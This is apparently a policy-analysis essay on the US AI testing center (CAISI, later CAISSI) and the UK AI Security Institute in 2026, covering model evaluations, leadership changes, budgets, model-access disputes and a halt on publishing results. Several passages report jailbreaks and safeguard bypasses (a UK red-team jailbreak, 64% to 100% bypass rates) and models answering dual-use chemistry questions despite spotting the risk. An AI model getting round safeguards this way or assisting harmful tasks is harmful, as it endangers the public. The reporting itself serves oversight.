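### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, is narrower and more technical. It covers capability and cost, and reports no tests of jailbreaks or political narratives. Anyone can download the model's weights, so the center could run it on rented processors without DeepSeek's help.

The staff wanted a single measure of ability across many benchmarks, and borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

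pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The staff estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting five subjects equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then converted ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

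| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
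| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 800 is 460 points below GPT-5.5's, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times lower. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The staff put DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, it seemed only about two months behind.

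Most of the gap comes from hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public science and mathematics tests. But developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and the top scores on these are so high that they hardly separate good models from better ones. Both are reasons to trust the center's broader set of tests over DeepSeek's selection. The eight-month figure still depends on how much weight each area gets. Hacking counts for a fifth of the total and rests on one benchmark, for which the staff had to estimate DeepSeek's score.

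The center's staff chose the benchmarks before seeing results, and they reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also published a finding that did not suit Lutnick's message. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

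### DualChem

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a different kind of test that came out of its partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale, an American company that builds data and tests for AI developers, and the center had announced a joint research agreement in February 2025, before Lutnick's changes. The government chose chemistry as the first subject.

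DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse. Scale wanted realistic questions that either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner might ask, to see how much a novice could gain from the answers. It kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them.

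Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and the models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

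This is useful evidence about weak safeguards across the industry. According to FedScoop, though, Scale gave the results for the models as a group, so readers cannot tell which companies' models did worst. Scale's head of policy said the government had to analyze the findings and make the policy decisions.

### Whose models the center wrote about

The center published six evaluations of particular models or model families between June 2025 and November 2026. All six were of Chinese models.

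| Published | Models | Developer | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | Capability, cost, security, political narratives |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Capability, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Capability, safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Moonshot AI | Hacking, safeguards |
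| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Hacking |

NIST's list of the center's news omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may omit others. Even so, the center's later evaluations clearly differ from the two it published before the renaming, which tested American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, jointly with the British institute.

The figure of more than 40 evaluations makes sense only as a count of those the center completed, most of which it did not publish. Some reports say the center "published" that many, but the public record contains far fewer, even allowing for gaps in NIST's list.

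The center's reports on Chinese models include both favorable and critical findings. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese, where its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited the center's findings on GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai. They also reported their own finding that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

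American models appear in these reports mainly as a standard for comparison, which affects how their dangerous abilities come across. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On another test, those models developed attacks that could run any code they chose on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. NIST's main finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leaders, but these results also mean that the American models were the most capable at hacking. NIST noted that the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

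### Possible innocent explanations

Confidentiality is the most obvious innocent explanation. The center tests American models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release, and companies might share less if they expected it to publish their models' weaknesses. It needs no agreement to test an open-weight Chinese model. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes "sustained collaboration" with government, and the center might lose some of that collaboration if it embarrassed its partners.

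But confidentiality cannot explain why the center published no separate evaluation of gpt-oss. OpenAI had made the model's weights public, so the center didn't need anyone's permission. It ran gpt-oss for both of its 2025 reports, but only for comparison with Chinese models. Voluntary agreements don't always prevent publication either, since the center had published its two evaluations of American models in 2024. UK AISI, which also depends on companies' cooperation, named Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it reported some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. However, both companies are foreign to the British government, which has less reason to protect them.

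AI companies sometimes publish the results of American testing themselves. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI wrote about its work with the two institutes, including two new vulnerabilities that NIST's testers had helped to find. Such disclosures help users, but the company decides what to include.

Safety is also a good reason to test Chinese models closely. Most of the leading ones are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can improve its safeguards later or cut off a customer. But this does not justify publishing nothing comparable on American models, which were more capable in the center's own tests.

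The simplest explanation is that the center followed White House instructions. NIST presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as a response to the Action Plan, which called for published evaluations of Chinese models. The orders the center received in June 2026 to stop publishing American results cannot have caused the pattern, since the three evaluations published before then were also all of Chinese models. The center did publicize risks in rivals' models more readily than in American ones, but its staff need not have been biased, and their measurements could be sound while the government chose whose models the public read about.

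### The second renaming

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as Executive Order 14434 and reports that it told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official communications and in documents other than statutes. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that he signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, who agreed to a separate accord.

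The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, within about a month of Trump's order. Anthropic's researchers still called it CAISI on the day of the order, and FedScoop described it as "recently renamed" on 28 October. NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September, so the center may have changed its name in the same week. The new name appears to follow from the order, without a separate decision on the center's remit like Lutnick's in 2025. But the order doesn't explain the whole name. Replacing the term alone would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", whereas the new name also adds "Advancing" and puts innovation ahead of standards.

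NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the six functions that Lutnick announced in June 2025, including the focus on "demonstrable risks" and the opposition to foreign regulation. NIST changed "AI" to "SI" throughout and replaced two references to its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". Lutnick had named that laboratory as the center's partner on standards. The center later sought comments on draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, now under the heading "SI-Driven Uplift".

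The order had less effect on anything Congress had named. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. Only Congress can write that definition into law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had directed the agency to develop, kept its old name on the retitled page. No statute mentions the center, so it had no such protection.

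The new vocabulary could also make an official warning harder to understand. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and many of their worst fears about loss of control concern such systems. American agencies now use the term for all AI, including spam filters. If the center warned about "super intelligence", readers could not tell from the term alone whether it meant those far more capable systems or AI in general.

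## Directors, budgets and access to models

A government can change what a testing body does without rewriting its remit, by replacing the director, keeping the budget small, or deciding which models the testers see and when. These methods attract less attention than a new name, and a government rarely has to defend them in public.

### Who runs the US center

The director of a testing body decides which models to examine first and when a finding is ready. The director also speaks for the staff when their superiors object. The Commerce Department chooses the US center's director and can replace that person just as easily.

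Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. She had worked in Biden's White House, and senior officials often leave when the presidency changes party, so her departure is weak evidence that the institute was under pressure.

In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out within days. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), a correspondent for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Mitchell wrote that the department had chosen Burns but decided to "go in another direction" while he was still completing the entry process.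 A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had really started the job, and only the Post's gives a reason for his removal. They may describe the same few days, since new officials usually spend their first days on entry formalities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says he reportedly lasted four days. Mitchell's article has a note that an earlier version said Burns would leave the center, which fits the Post's account better.

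The Post's reason is also plausible. Anthropic, Burns's former employer, had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". If the Post is right, the administration removed Burns as director because of where he had worked, before he had tested anything. Burns would also have had an ordinary conflict of interest, because he would soon have had to judge Anthropic's models. But his career was already public knowledge when the department chose him.

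His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He stayed about three months. In that time the center signed new testing agreements and received orders to stop publishing results on American models, and another part of the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Fall resigned in July, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). In its statement, the department named a successor but gave no reason for the resignation, so it is unclear whether any of these events contributed.

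Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head of the center and was still doing both jobs in November. He also has to run and defend the rest of NIST, so a dispute over one AI finding could reduce support for the agency's other work.

### The line to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center, which would have been in April, the month Burns was removed.

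A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Burns's hiring may have been one of them, since according to the Post the White House would not accept the department's choice.

In November, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP they feared the White House might have findings altered or muted to please the technology industry, but the story gives no example of an altered finding.

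Still, an informal reporting line is hard for outsiders to check. It leaves no order for Congress to read, and on paper the center remains part of NIST. If a White House official told the staff to drop a test, the only public sign might be that no result appeared.

### The British institute's leaders

The UK institute has also had a high turnover, with three directors in under three years. The first was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant. Adam Beaumont was in charge in 2025, and by September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI. No removal like that of Burns has come to light in Britain.

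On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete asking for a meeting with the institute to be arranged urgently. It had first asked in July, but nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

For much of this period, Jade Leung was the institute's closest link to the prime minister, as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was to appoint a new adviser later.

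Leung's two jobs gave the institute's technical staff a direct route to the head of government, but also made her responsible for both testing AI and promoting it. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. A finding that threatened growth would have put her in an awkward position, although her departure for personal reasons does not suggest that this happened.

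The 2026 reorganization of government departments moved the institute from the technology department, where it began, to the Cabinet Office, bringing it physically and politically closer to the prime minister's office at No 10 Downing Street. The institute's minister, Narayan, attends Cabinet and holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on a committee letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The institute has therefore left a department whose job included promoting technology, but its minister still has a post in one that promotes business.

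### What each body has to spend

The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The UK institute reports a budget of £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is between eight and nine times the American amount.

The American figure is the center's yearly allocation, the same amount Congress provided in 2024, so the center seems to have had no increase while the number of American developers with announced testing agreements grew from two to five. It also gets help from outside its budget. Experts from other agencies take part in its evaluations, and companies contribute staff and computing power. The UK institute pays for a wider program, including studies of AI's social effects and probably some of its research grants, so the difference in spending on model tests alone may be smaller than eightfold.

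| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | £66 million, about $86 million |
| Staff | About 30 in January 2025, with departures since | 23 technical researchers in early 2024, over 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Director in late 2026 | NIST's director, acting | Henry de Zoete |
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Cabinet Office |

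The staff figures are old and count different things, since the American one covers everybody, but they show how tight the center's budget is. Divided among 30 people, $10 million is about $333,000 each, which has to cover salaries, offices, contractors and computing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has had to recruit on lower salaries than private companies pay, but they judge that it has still drawn top technical people into government.

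A small budget forces a testing body to choose what it studies. The White House told the US center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and every employee who works on those has less time for American ones. If the center can't afford the staff to study loss of control, that study won't happen, even if nobody forbids it.

The Trump administration has gone well beyond a flat budget at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the country's physical and computer infrastructure. The Brennan Center, a legal research group in New York, reports in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and proposed cutting another $700 million.

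CISA has since taken on some of the work on testing AI. In an order of 2 June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary process in which developers submit models for classified tests of the models' hacking ability. He assigned the design of the process to CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and limited the Commerce Department to a consultative role. A government can also sideline a testing body by giving important new work to other agencies. The US center kept its existing agreements and, according to Reuters, has a part in the administration's testing framework, but it no longer looks like the obvious place for the most sensitive tests.

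Supporters of more funding for the center include some of the companies it tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support, ABC News reports. A company can have good commercial reasons to do so, since a well-staffed center can finish tests sooner and may save the company from dealing with several agencies. The center's dependence on such supporters would become a problem if it had unfavorable findings about one of them.

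### What companies agree to share

Neither body can test a closed model unless the developer provides it. The US center announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The center had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

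The agreements let government testers examine models before and after release. They also allow joint research and tests in classified settings. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. A tester with only the public version may see it refuse to help with an attack, and learn little about what the model could do if someone got around the refusals.

"Frequently" implies that developers sometimes do not give access. A company can refuse to provide a model, or provide it so late that staff have only a few days to test it. It can also withhold the version without safeguards, or details of how it trained the model. A test under these conditions may produce an accurate result that is still too reassuring.

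A company can choose to offer more, as Anthropic later did. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, it offered the US government "expanded early access" to its models and safeguards, significant computing power, and technical staff to work beside the government's testers. It offered early access only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic will presumably be the first to judge whether a new model does that.

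Testing time is also limited. An early draft of Trump's June order gave the government 90 days to test a model, but the Brennan Center reports that Trump rejected it over concerns that it would hurt innovation. The final order allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House post as Trump's AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition after that change.

The agreements are voluntary in law, so a developer can in theory ignore the government's concerns and release its model when the 30 days are up. But the Brennan Center argues that companies know they could face legal and financial trouble if they did. In June 2026, companies saw what the government could do outside the agreements.

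### The ban on foreign users in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The UK institute had tested both before their release. A week after the release, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

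The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, as saying that he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak within a few hours. It got the model to answer single malicious questions and, after two more days, sometimes to take several steps of an attack. Davies called this substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a complete universal jailbreak, which is compatible with his claim.

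Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

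Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it the day before the government ordered the ban. As far as the public record shows, the center's tests did not prompt the ban. Axios' *They screwed us* quotes officials who were already angry with Anthropic, partly because a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all eight could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defense, but it suggests the government acted before comparing Fable 5 with any other model.

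According to Anthropic, the US developer of Fable 5, the center later tested the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

The ban came too late to affect the British pre-release tests, but it stopped follow-up work. Its wording made no exception for British officials, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organization, told The Stack that while the ban lasted, the UK institute could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government.

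A similar order issued a month earlier would have stopped the British tests completely. The Stack could not establish whether Davies's jailbreak had contributed to the ban, and the Wall Street Journal attributed the ban to Amazon's report. But the ban could still discourage British testers from publicizing weaknesses in American models, because they now know Washington might respond by cutting off their access.

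*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, suggested that the order could begin a wider shift toward treating AI as a security matter. A University of Surrey paper recommended that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from Washington would protect the UK institute's access better than Anthropic's goodwill, because Anthropic had wanted to keep its models available but could not.

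### The hold on British testing in September

The White House soon began to control access to models before release as well. In late June, Cairncross's and Kratsios's White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

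On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026), relaying a Financial Times report in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Anthropic said only a set of US organizations could have the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

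Politico offered an explanation three weeks later, reporting that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British testers until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first because "they're American companies".

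That aim is reasonable, because a model that can break into computer networks gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government may want to repair its own systems before it lets even an ally use the model. But the official also described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". The UK institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, so either the policy had since become stricter or the US government had finished its tests of those models early enough to leave the UK institute time for its own.

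The White House then withdrew the request, as the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called the withdrawal a softer stance toward international work on AI safety.

| 2026 | Event | British institute's position |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic shares Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for testing | Access before release |
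| 12 June | Commerce Department bans foreign users | No access to either model |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the ban | Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day, while Anthropic and Washington discuss wider access to Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organizations | No access before release |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | New OpenAI and Anthropic models must wait for US tests |
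| 11 October | Telegraph reports the reversal | Companies may share models again |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The delay for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at 40 days from its release to the news of the reversal. The reversal left the companies free to refuse access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and want it to develop other work, such as helping to build a British industry of private AI testers.

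The UK institute depends for access to models on the companies and the US government, neither of which Britain controls. This makes it harder for British ministers to use access to steer the institute, but it gives the US government a way to influence a foreign body that it neither funds nor staffs. The US center's own government can help it get models from reluctant companies, and can also tell it what to do with them.

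### Whether closeness brings money and attention

Some people welcome the US center's move toward the White House, telling the Associated Press that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The move could also make the center's warnings more useful by getting them to Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices, which already influence who gets new models, before those offices decide. If the center reports through NIST and the Commerce Department, the decision may come first, as it apparently did with Fable 5.

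British experience partly supports this argument. Sunak took a personal interest in AI, and his government gave the Taskforce an initial £100 million before the institute existed. Funding continued under later prime ministers, and for a time the institute's chief technology officer advised the prime minister directly. A small unit deep inside a technical agency would be unlikely to get the same support.

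But the British institute had that money well before the reorganization moved it into the Cabinet Office, so a leader's interest probably mattered more than the organization chart. The American version also has a problem that money would not fix. The offices that would hear the center's findings first also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 and asked both companies to keep models from the British. A finding could show that one of those decisions was wrong, and the same officials would help manage the people who found it.

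The promised benefits were also slow to arrive. In November 2026, about seven months after Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, it still had a $10 million allocation and no permanent director.

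## The order to stop publishing American test results

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The officials never released the instruction, and outsiders know of it mainly through this article by Amrith Ramkumar, who relied on unnamed sources.

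### What officials reportedly told the center

The officials wanted the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's article. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came as concern grew that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The Journal expected the center to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

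Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the Journal had cited several people familiar with the matter and that the instruction covered reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Neither summary limits the instruction to American models. However, the center resumed publishing on Chinese models within six weeks but has released no separate evaluation of an American one, so in practice the instruction became a halt on American results.

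The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Members of Congress later wrote to the administration about the reported order, but they cited the Journal, so their letters are not independent confirmation. The report is still credible, since it had several sources and the White House could easily have denied it but did not.

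### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains nothing about the center's publications, so officials must have separately given the instruction to stop publishing test results. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks. For example, Trump told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to form a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and help distribute fixes.

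In the order's third section, on frontier models, Trump gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a secret set of tests for comparing models. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, its signals intelligence agency) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the cybersecurity agency). They had to consult Cairncross, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

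The tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify for special treatment, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or deceived its operators. This is hard to reconcile with the reported reason for ordering the center to stop publishing test results, which included biological weapons.

The next step is to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon representatives. Trump left the Commerce Department and NIST out of this smaller group. He also put no number or description of the threshold in the order, so a later NSA director could raise it without the public noticing.

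The order allows the government to share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It is less clear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read the order as giving that decision to the NSA's director. The wording more naturally gives it to the three departments that run the tests, since the sentence on sharing describes their duties and the sentence on the NSA's director refers only to "such a determination". NIST does not decide on either reading, and Trump did not list the public among the recipients.

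The departments also had to design a voluntary review with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company can work with the government to choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. Trump did not specify how long the partners would have the model before its public release, so the public may wait more than 30 days.

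BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had pushed to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14. Trump added that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

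### The center's place under the order

Trump did not name the center in the order. The center's only formal connection to the classified tests is through the director of NIST, whom the three departments must consult. This requirement was added late, since the May draft did not list the Commerce Secretary among the people to consult, according to BGR Group. The connection became slightly stronger by accident in July, when the center's director resigned and NIST's director took over as acting head.

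NIST still describes the center as the leader of "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. That division of labor would be reasonable if the center could publish its unclassified work. But Trump gave the NSA the decisive judgment on hacking, the subject of many of the center's best tests. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that the center was already doing.

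Rivalry between officials may therefore have contributed to the stop. The Journal described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, though Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the two men had clashed. A more innocent explanation for a short pause is that publishing detailed hacking scores while the NSA was choosing its threshold might have let outsiders work out roughly where the threshold lay. That reason would weaken once the new process was running. On 7 August, six days after the deadline, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described the process as still taking shape, with many details confidential.

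### What the center has published since June

By December 2026 the center had partly resumed publishing. According to NIST, the center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later, and a shorter assessment of GLM-5.3 came out in September. NIST's list of the center's news in early December also included two guidance documents, one a draft open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

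The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it reported on 8 November, in the story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But no separate evaluation of an American model has appeared since 2024, and neither the White House nor NIST seems to have announced an end to the pause.

Without the Journal's article, few readers of the center's website would have noticed the instruction. When it came, the center had not published a separate evaluation of an American model for about 18 months. Its reports on Chinese models show no unusual gap either. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, compared with 20 weeks between the two before that.

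The center also continued to publish American models' scores for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The testers give a model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code.

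| Model | ExploitBench | Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21% | 39% |

The staff ran the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Less than six weeks after officials had reportedly stopped publication, partly over fears about Mythos, the center included a Mythos model's hacking scores in a public report. Either somebody approved an exception for comparisons or nobody thought the scores themselves were dangerous.

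### Testing the case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. Attackers could copy a working exploit or jailbreak from a report. Even a bare score may help them choose which model to try, and may show a foreign government how far ahead American companies are. Companies also have secrets to protect, especially before a release. Trump's order offers them terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which may persuade them to share more than they would with a tester that published everything.

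These reasons apply much better to some results than to others.

| Result | Danger in publishing it | How far the danger justifies secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code, jailbreak prompts, unfixed software flaws | Attackers can use them at once | Fully, at least until the developer has fixed the problem |
| Questions and answers in a secret test | Developers can train on them, and some may reveal what governments know about weapons | Fully, while the test is in use |
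| Scores of an unreleased model | They expose a company's plans and warn attackers before defenders are ready | Until release, or until defenders have had time to prepare |
| Hacking scores of a released model | They help attackers choose a model | Weakly, since the center and the developers already print such scores |
| The fact that safeguards failed, without the method | Others may start looking for the same weakness | For long enough to repair it |
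| Signs that a model deceives testers or evades human control | Little practical help to an attacker | Hardly at all, if the testers leave out technical details |
| Which subjects the staff tested, and how many models | Almost none | Not at all |

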